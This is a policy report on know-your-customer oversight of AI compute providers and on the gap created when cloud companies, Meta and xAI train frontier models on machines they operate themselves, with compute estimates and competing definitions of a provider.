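# Cloud companies that train frontier AI models on their own computing capacity, and what this means for customer verification

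## What is customer verification at compute providers, and what does it take for granted?

Customer verification, or "know your customer" (KYC), is the practice of finding out who a client is, who owns it and what it wants a service for. Banks have done this for decades. Since 2023, researchers and companies including Microsoft have proposed it for firms that rent out the computing power used to train advanced AI models. A government could then learn from these providers who is building the most capable systems, and could have them refuse some customers. This assumes that developers rent from a separate company. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the largest providers, also train their own models on their own machines, and Meta and xAI built large clusters without having a public cloud business, so in those cases there is no customer to verify.

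### Compute, accelerators and renting

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of data. This is done through arithmetic, and the computing power it takes is called *compute*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as a single calculation, typically a multiplication or an addition. An operation is also called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes so many operations that policy documents count them in powers of ten. A common reference point in US policy is 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

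The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which run huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. An Nvidia H100, a leading accelerator when Heim and colleagues wrote, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. One such chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Developers therefore link many thousands of them into a cluster, and the size of a training run is roughly a product of four quantities:

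*operations = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilization × time*

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. Those inputs actually give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. Either way, the run takes tens of thousands of chips, and they need very fast links because they work on the same model and must keep exchanging results.

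Few organizations can pay for such a cluster up front, so many developers rent. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider owns the building, chips, power supply and cooling, while the customer connects to the machines over a network and runs its own software on them. The provider bills by chip and by hour, so it knows what hardware a customer has, how the machines connect and how long the customer keeps them. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider supplies computing power only from moment to moment and can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. Nobody can do this to a chip once it has been exported, so a provider keeps control that a chip seller lacks.

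### The scheme of Egan and Heim

The idea of applying KYC to compute providers came partly from a cloud company. Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, proposed licenses for AI data centers and suggested that their operators report any use of compute that looks like a large training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) developed the idea in detail for the United States. That paper and the later one by Heim and colleagues are proposals, and the rules that governments went on to write differ from both.

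The scheme begins with a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the level of the leading models of 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2, so that it would cover only a handful of developers, all able to afford compliance. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, though stronger defenses against misuse might justify raising it.

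The provider then has to work out which customers will cross the threshold. It usually knows about large orders in advance, because accelerators are scarce and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually passes through a sales team. Where the final amount is uncertain, the provider counts chip-hours as they accumulate, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without having completed the checks loses access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much as one.

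For customers above the threshold, the provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, board members and tax number. It also identifies key personnel and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it) and records their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. It checks all this against government registries. The customer states in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider looks into anyone the customer sublets it to.

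After the contract starts, the provider continues to monitor the customer at a high level. It watches for orders that grow beyond the stated project, and for usage that looks like training when the customer said it would run a finished model. Egan and Heim concede that a stated purpose is hard to verify, since training and running a model both need many accelerators. They rule out any inspection of code and data, and would have the provider rely on the type of cluster, its network and its chip-hours.

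Providers would then report some customers to the government. Signs that a customer is "high-risk" include a place on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for significantly more compute than developers use for current cutting-edge models. All but the last concern who the customer is. The last concerns the size of what the customer is building, and could apply as easily to a famous American company as to a front for a foreign army.

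The last step is to refuse service to certain customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the Commerce Department bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute without a license to organizations on its Entity List, a register of parties subject to export restrictions. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules. Providers would record each decision to grant or deny access, and would face penalties if they failed to meet their obligations.

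Interconnected, a technology blog that welcomed the idea shortly before the 2023 executive order, objected to the scheme's threshold. It argued that if the worry is hostile foreigners, even a tiny job run by a blacklisted company matters, so providers should check who their customers are rather than how much computing they use. The blog also expected compliance duties to entrench the big clouds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. That objection is strongest against checks on every cloud user. Heim and colleagues answer that a high threshold leaves only a few corporations to check, and that privacy law protects people much more strictly than it protects companies.

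### What the scheme borrows from banks

US banks must identify their customers and the owners behind them, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. These duties are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, enforces them. Egan and Heim based their proposal for compute providers on these duties, almost item by item. They also warn against weak enforcement, because banks largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

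It was also from banking that they took the problem of "structuring". Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with something to hide bring in several smaller sums. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, defines the offense by its purpose: a person who splits a transaction in order to evade the report has structured it, even if no single bank ever sees more than $10,000 in a day. Two deposits of $9,900 in one week are a reason to look further and no proof. (Egan and Heim credit the 2001 PATRIOT Act with making structuring a crime, but the prohibition is older and the act only extended it.)

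A developer could likewise split a training run between accounts or providers so that each part looks harmless. A provider should be able to spot a split between its own accounts fairly easily. To detect a split across providers, competitors would have to exchange customer information, which may conflict with US antitrust law, and Egan and Heim ask for official guidance on that point. Heim and colleagues thought the risk was modest. If the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, an evader would have to find more than ten providers with large clusters and stay unnoticed at all of them. They add that providers should measure the rate of use as well as the total, to catch a customer who trains part of a model at one provider and continues at the next. Their argument is now a little weaker. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025)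 describes methods that let distant groups of chips train one model with little communication. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the groups synchronized only every 38 minutes.

The banking model has loosened since 2023. Egan and Heim hoped that a new duty on US companies to report their owners to FinCEN would help providers see through shell companies. FinCEN permanently dropped that duty in August 2026, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Several states have sued, and a win could bring the duty back, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Unless that happens, a compute provider would have to find out who owns an American customer largely on its own.

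### Four roles for the provider

Egan and Heim treat the provider mainly as an identity checker. In a March 2024 paper with six others, they describe a wider job for it as an intermediary between governments and AI developers, like an airline that checks passengers and keeps records on them for the state. They divide this job into four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible Heim and colleagues thought it in 2024 |
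|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, machines and networks, and with them the customer's model and data | Adequate against opportunists, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on who used how much compute | Highly feasible; providers already collect much of it, for billing among other things |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity, the type of work on the machines and the amount of compute | Likely feasible; checks on particular code or data would need direct access to them |
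| Enforcer | Limits or ends a rule-breaker's access | Highly feasible for whole accounts, not yet possible for a single model |

As a record keeper, a compute provider mostly stores data. Heim and colleagues would often have it share that data only when a law or a warrant requires it, though they allow that a regulator may want to hear of large training runs immediately. The records would also help investigators trace which developer had trained a system after an accident.

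Verification requires more of the provider. Suppose developers must notify the government before a training run above some threshold, and one of them says it has used its rented cluster to train several small models. The provider can check that statement against the number of accelerators in use, the traffic between them and their power draw. *Compute accounting* estimates how many operations a customer has used, while *workload classification* tries to distinguish training from other work. In one study cited by Heim and colleagues, classifiers distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. They warn against relying on this figure, because in most such research the scientists ran the test workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer who wants to hide a training run can also disguise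 its pattern, though this makes the run somewhat less efficient.

A provider that enforces the rules can act before a developer breaks them. It could withhold a large cluster until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained an approval. It could also slow or suspend a suspicious job while someone investigates, much as a bank holds a payment.

### The separate customer

Heim and colleagues illustrate this with diagrams of a regulator, a compute provider and an AI company. The provider secures the AI company's model, records its computing use, verifies its claims and, if necessary, cuts off its access. Much of the value of this arrangement comes from the provider being a separate company. A regulator who doubts a developer's account of a training run can check it against the provider's billing records, which the provider keeps for its own purposes.

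The triangle assumes that AI developers rent their compute. Egan and Heim write that the demand for compute makes it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centers. Interconnected likewise wrote that, by and large, companies that want to build AI will rent, apart from the occasional wealthy one. This is true of most companies, but a compute threshold selects the developers with the largest training runs, which are the ones best able to afford their own machines. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the hyperscalers, the owners of the largest data centers, or in partnership with them.

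Later work has mostly kept this three-party arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud providers log each user's activity and deny large amounts of compute to unverified users. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes KYC for training as dealing with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, notes that the usage data providers collect does not cover "on-premises" compute, the machines that an organization runs for itself.

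Both of the original teams recognized in-house use as an exception. Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power, in most cases a cloud company, but they also suggest a broader reading. They write that it could be desirable for large technology companies that use their AI compute internally to monitor that use and keep records in line with the scheme, and they leave the details to further research. They hoped to build the scheme on an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021 to make IaaS providers verify account holders, but they thought that covering in-house use would probably need new legal authority. The order concerns account holders, so it is hard to apply to in-house use, which involves no account.

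Microsoft's paper had proposed a license that applies to the data center, so a developer could also build and operate its own cloud as long as it met the same technical standards and obligations.

Heim and colleagues are firmer than either. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include companies such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to their own staff. They say a large technology company should not escape the guidelines by labeling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to call itself a customer. This settles who falls under the scheme, but it does not supply the missing third party. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer within one firm would have reason to collude, and they ask for additional outside scrutiny in such cases.

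## Which cloud companies train frontier models on their own machines?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the three largest clouds, but some of their AI laboratories are much more advanced than others. Google has competed with the leading developers for years. Microsoft has released its own language models since 2023, but until recently it relied on OpenAI for the most capable ones. Amazon's role in frontier AI is mostly to provide the machines on which other developers train. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates the laboratories at Google and Meta as much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon in *AI Chip Owners*, its online database of who holds the world's AI chips. That assessment seems to predate Microsoft's models from June 2026 onward.

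### Google

Google DeepMind, the company's laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first model in the current Gemini 4 line in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026, describing it as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defense. It became available to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13. In May, Epoch AI had ranked Google DeepMind behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model works through a long programming task by itself, but still considered it a serious contender (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

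Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Google trained this previous-generation model on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the accelerators it designs for its data centers. The card does not give the number of chips or their location. Google very likely trained Gemini 4 on TPUs too, because they make up around three quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other large owners of compute rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

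Google owns more AI compute than any other company, and Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind mostly uses its parent's machines. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its data centers to outside customers, including Google. If Google trains a model there, SpaceX could verify Google as a customer.

Three competitors of Google DeepMind rent computing capacity from Google. Anthropic has used Google's TPUs for years, and in April 2026 it signed a contract for several more gigawatts of capacity. (The industry measures large data centers by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt corresponds to very roughly a million H100s.) OpenAI became a customer in 2025. Meta signed a six-year, $10 billion contract the same year (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

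### Microsoft

Microsoft gained access to frontier models through OpenAI. It invested billions of dollars in the company, rented it computing capacity, sold its models to Azure cloud customers and built them into products such as Copilot. The two companies loosened their ties when they renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI models for Azure customers. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the revised terms as freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. Ali Farhadi, the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in an August interview for *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

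Microsoft took a large step in that direction on June 2, 2026, when Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, presented seven models. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) stressed that Microsoft AI had developed all of them in-house. One was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Microsoft trained it from scratch, without distilling other companies' models, a shortcut that involves training on their outputs.

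Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the model's training hardware in unusual detail. The team trained the base model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in a single cluster at one site. Microsoft operates this cluster within Azure, in its own data centers. The report says the training took place "primarily" on infrastructure that Microsoft owns in Phoenix, Arizona, so some of the work may have happened elsewhere. The team also had other Nvidia systems for development and testing.

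The same company therefore owned the machines, operated them and developed the model. Its teams still divide some of the work. Azure teams helped prepare the software the laboratory uses to access the clusters, while the laboratory has its own system for reserving machines and scheduling jobs.

MAI-Thinking-1 was a strong model for its size, but it was not at the frontier. Microsoft compared it with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, across many tests and called it competitive. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of long software engineering tasks.

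Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15. Pre-training, the first stage of training, took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Microsoft used half as many chips for the June model. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and uses 80 billion of them at a time.

Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperforms the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a Business Insider article. The comparison measures how well each model predicts patterns in data. A base model needs further training before it can serve as an assistant, so a lead at this stage does not guarantee a better product. Suleyman also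 said that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models. Few developers can compare their models with a rival's in this way, but Microsoft can because it is also OpenAI's investor and cloud provider.

On November 17 Microsoft released seven more models, mostly for particular kinds of work. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It also reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. On these figures, Microsoft is at or near the frontier in coding and cyber defense. Its website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 for general reasoning at the time.

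Microsoft also designs its own accelerator, the Maia 200, but it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on Nvidia chips. It uses the Maia 200 to run the finished model, and reports that the chip produces over 40% more text than a GB200 system for the same rack power. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a presentation to developers, Microsoft AI described combining its own models and chips as "owning the full stack".

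That description does not fit all of Azure, because Microsoft leases part of its capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. One of them, CoreWeave, earned about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that 45% of that came from Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents such capacity to its own customers. An Azure customer may therefore be using a third company's machines, even though Microsoft's own laboratory did its main training run on machines that Microsoft owns.

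OpenAI remains the most important rival that rents computing capacity from Microsoft, though it now also relies on Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Microsoft also hosts Anthropic's models for Azure customers.

### Amazon

Amazon offers its own models, called Nova, through its cloud, Amazon Web Services. It trained the first generation, released in December 2024, on Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium accelerators. In May 2026 Epoch AI knew little about the scale of frontier work at Amazon or Microsoft, but thought both might already be using a great deal of compute, given the size of the companies. Microsoft has since published chip counts for two of its training runs, which makes the size of its effort easier to judge.

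Much more is known about the computing capacity Amazon provides to Anthropic. Amazon's Project Rainier includes a campus in Indiana that held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user. An industry analyst believes that Amazon has set aside a second large site, in Mississippi, for Anthropic. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Anthropic was using around 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

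These sites have a customer separate from the cloud company, as Heim and colleagues assumed. The arrangement is growing. Anthropic signed a contract with Amazon in April 2026 for several more gigawatts of capacity, with one gigawatt of it, on Trainium chips, due within the year. OpenAI became an Amazon customer in February.

### How much compute the cloud companies own

Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they have, and the chips differ so much that a simple count would mean little. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an Nvidia H100, which can perform 1,979 trillion. (An H100 runs about half as fast in the more precise number format common in training.) A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as 2.3 million H100e.

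Epoch AI starts its estimates with the revenue of the companies that sell chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For TPUs, the main evidence is the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that covers 90% of the results.

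Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the four largest individual owners. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5.0 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.9 million. TPUs provided about 3.7 million of these and Nvidia chips about 1.2 million.

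The figures are reasonable but inexact guides to size. They count chips that vendors have delivered, which can take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The conversion to H100e uses peak speeds, which real workloads do not reach. The data also leave out smuggled chips and attribute some jointly owned data centers to a single company.

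### How much of it frontier developers use

Cloud companies also use their chips for customers, advertising systems and search, so a company with many chips may not do much training. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

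| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly the parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly the parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly the parent company's |

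The evidence differs by developer. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of Nvidia hardware and the mix of chips Nvidia sold. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing, gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an investor memo by OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to skew it. Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for this.

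Google publishes no total for Google DeepMind, so Epoch AI had to work downward from the whole fleet:

*compute used by DeepMind = compute owned by Google × share in operation × DeepMind's share*

With the median values, this is 5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or about 1.6 million H100e. The last factor, DeepMind's share, is the hardest to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves the cloud business. That half includes some DeepMind work, because companies use Gemini through the cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which average to 46%. It says the split involves "significant guesswork" and gives a 90% range of 32% to 67% for DeepMind's share.

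The ranges in the table are widest for the two laboratories inside large technology companies. The upper bound is about 2.5 times the lower one for Google DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's laboratory, but only 1.75 times for OpenAI. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, so ownership alone does not explain the difference. SpaceXAI did most of its work in two data centers that Epoch AI could study directly, and it had few other uses for them. Google and Meta spread frontier research, advertising systems and other work across huge fleets of chips, and outsiders cannot see how they divide them. An outsider can estimate to within a factor of two how much computing capacity such a company owns, but not how much its laboratory has.

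A single training run is even harder to spot in fleet totals. The 16,000 GB200s used to train MAI-Base-2 equal about 40,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. That would be little more than 1% of the compute Google had in operation at the end of 2025.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. This is 38% of the world's working AI compute if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. In May, Epoch AI concluded from rougher figures that the five probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images, video or biology.

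For customer verification, the split between renters and owners matters more than the total. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent, account for about 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100e. The three developers inside companies with their own data centers account for the other 3.2 million or so, which includes a small amount that Meta rented. About half of the five developers' compute was in-house at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind alone had about a quarter of the total. The split for training alone could differ, because the estimates include inference, which took up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The estimates also exclude whatever compute Microsoft and Amazon used for their own models.

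The rented half has been growing quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and the company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e that xAI built for itself. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

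If both companies kept renting computing capacity, a growing share of frontier training would take place where a provider can see the customer. But both are reportedly interested in owning hardware too, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

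## What about Meta and xAI, which built clusters without a cloud business?

Until 2026, Meta and xAI were the clearest examples of developers that no compute provider could screen. Each built data centers for its own use, trained its own models there and had no outside customers to verify. xAI gained an outside customer by May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent a large part of its capacity. Meta was exploring similar deals by July. Renting out capacity did not require either firm to change how it trains its own models, so the two are a good test of how a rule should define a compute provider.

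### Meta

Meta uses many of its accelerators to choose which posts and advertisements people see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total and more than OpenAI rented. In mid-2025, outsiders estimated that Meta split its compute about equally between these recommendation systems and frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then made frontier AI a much higher priority and promised the new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute".

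The laboratory's models are called Muse. Muse Spark 1.1, a model for coding and other agentic work, came out around July 2026. Outside developers can use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on Meta's machines. A stronger model, Muse Wonder, followed in the third quarter. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model" when Meta (2026) reported that quarter's results.

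Meta's two best-known AI sites are Prometheus, in Ohio, and Hyperion, in Louisiana. When Zuckerberg announced them in July 2025, he said that Prometheus would come online in 2026 with about one gigawatt of capacity and that Hyperion could grow to five gigawatts over several years. Five gigawatts is more than twice the capacity of all the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Meta rents the Hyperion campus from a joint venture it set up in October 2025 with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. Meta kept a 20% stake in the venture, which is spending about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. In July 2026 Meta announced another venture, with the asset manager BlackRock, to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas.

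Meta seeks outside money because of the scale of its spending. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, forecast capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. Free cash flow, the money left after such investments, was only $784 million that quarter. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending had nearly doubled in a year by the next results.

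Even so, Meta cannot meet all its needs with its own machines. Besides its contract with Google, it has signed large ones with Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. In June 2026 it also contracted for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power from Crusoe, a data center company, at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). That is very roughly 1.6 million H100e, which is large even compared with the 2.3 million Meta owned at the end of 2025. Where Meta rents chips, the provider can verify it like any other customer. Some of Meta's training may therefore already take place under a provider's oversight, and only the part on machines Meta operates itself is fully in-house.

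### xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is Elon Musk's AI company and now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. It does most of its work at two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that they held around 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or about nine-tenths of the compute xAI was using. The company reportedly has smaller sites in Portland and Georgia as well, and it rented from Oracle at least through 2024.

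Both sites are easily large enough for training runs of the size that policymakers worry about. If xAI used all 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1 for one run, again at 34% utilization, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about 12 days. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e. The company would probably not use the whole site for a single run, but a tenth of that capacity could reach 10^26 operations in less than a month.

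Outside investors helped pay for these machines too. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising $20 billion through a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. Formally, then, xAI may be renting chips that only it uses, from a company created to finance them.

### How the two firms came to have compute to sell

By May 20, 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

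Google also rents from SpaceX, so SpaceX now has customers to verify. Anthropic's training on Colossus 1 again involves a separate company that could check what Anthropic reports.

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had about 3.2 million H100e in-house and 2.9 million rented. The lease moves Colossus 1 from the in-house group to the rented one, which makes the rented group larger. Even so, if xAI completes the expansion of Colossus 2, it will have more capacity for its own use there than the two sites had together at the end of 2025, unless Anthropic takes well over half of it. No provider would check xAI's own runs there.

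Meta moved more slowly. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that it was building a cloud business to sell excess AI compute, which would put it in competition with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). The plans were still in development and could change, according to *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026). After the report, Meta's shares rose by more than 10%, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds with Meta as a major customer, fell by 10.8% and 12.4%.

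Anthropic soon emerged as a possible first customer. It was in early talks to lease capacity from Meta, Constantin (2026) wrote on July 17 in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*. The New York Times put the value at up to $10 billion over two years, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic*.

On the July 29 results call, Zuckerberg still spoke of "potentially selling compute directly" and said that Meta was getting many offers for its compute, at a significant premium over what it had paid. When an analyst asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies if it might sell its own, he answered that there is "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that Meta also has valuable internal uses for it. He thought selling all of it for a short-term profit would be foolish, because he expects "selling intelligence",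 meaning access to models and agents, to have much higher margins than selling compute. He said Meta would use a substantial amount for training in any case, so that it could be a leading laboratory.

### Defining a provider by its machines or by its service

A rule could define a compute provider by the machines it controls or by the service it offers. Heim and colleagues take the first approach. They focus on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, and their term "compute provider" also covers a firm that supplies its own staff. The 2021 executive order on IaaS account holders takes the second approach, defining a provider as a company that offers computing capacity to customers and giving it duties that concern those customers.

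The table applies both definitions to training runs at the two companies.

| Training run | Provider defined by the machines it controls | Provider defined by its service to customers |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's own, before the lease | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's, on Colossus 1 | Covered | Covered |
| xAI's own, after the lease | Covered | Not covered |
| Meta's own, on machines it operates | Covered | Not covered |
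| Meta's own, on chips rented from a cloud company | Covered, through the cloud company | Covered, through the cloud company |

Defining a provider by the service it offers makes sense if a government mainly wants to know who is renting American chips, but it works badly for tracking large training runs. SpaceX became a provider under this definition when it took on Anthropic as a customer. Its new duties concern only its customers, so the checks still don't cover a Grok model trained on Colossus 2.

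Meta could enter and leave such a scheme through a fairly small deal. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs at most about $50,000 a year per H100e, and less if the rented part of Colossus 2 is large. At that price, $5 billion a year would rent about 100,000 H100e from Meta, or about 4% of what it owned at the end of 2025. That one lease would make Meta a compute provider, but only until the two years were up if it had no other customers by then. Throughout that time, it could keep training its own models on the other 96% of its chips.

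Whether a rule for compute providers covers Meta also depends on what Meta sells. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that only offer access to finished models, so selling Muse Spark through an API would not make Meta a compute provider to those customers. The exclusion is reasonable because a customer who sends requests to Muse Spark does not control the hardware and cannot use it to train a rival frontier model. But Zuckerberg expects to make more money from selling access to models than from renting out chips. If Meta therefore keeps its chips for itself, a rule that covers only companies providing computing capacity to customers will not apply to it, however large its training runs become.

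Neither firm is likely to turn customers away just to avoid verification, because a few identity checks cost very little next to a contract worth billions of dollars. Meta's decision will depend on the price of compute, its investors and its own need for chips. Li said on the same results call that Meta wanted to keep the flexibility "to have the compute when we need it". Meta might therefore take back rented capacity just when it is preparing a large training run of its own, and a service-based rule would then stop covering those chips.

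A definition based on ownership also has a weakness, because of how these companies finance their data centers. At Hyperion, the joint venture owns the buildings and Meta operates the computers inside. If xAI's financing went ahead as Bloomberg described, some of the chips at Colossus 2 legally belong to a company set up to hold them. A regulator that asked these owners about a training run would learn little, because they do not schedule the work or see the traffic between chips. If a law covered only providers that both own and operate a data center, a developer could fall outside it by selling the building to investors and renting it back.

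A safer definition of the provider is the firm that operates the accelerators and decides who may use them. At Hyperion that is Meta, whoever owns the buildings. At Colossus 1 it is presumably SpaceX, although the contract could give Anthropic so much control that the two would have to share the duties. Under this definition, leasing or selling the building would not remove a large training run from the scheme, but a developer that trains in-house would still keep the records itself.

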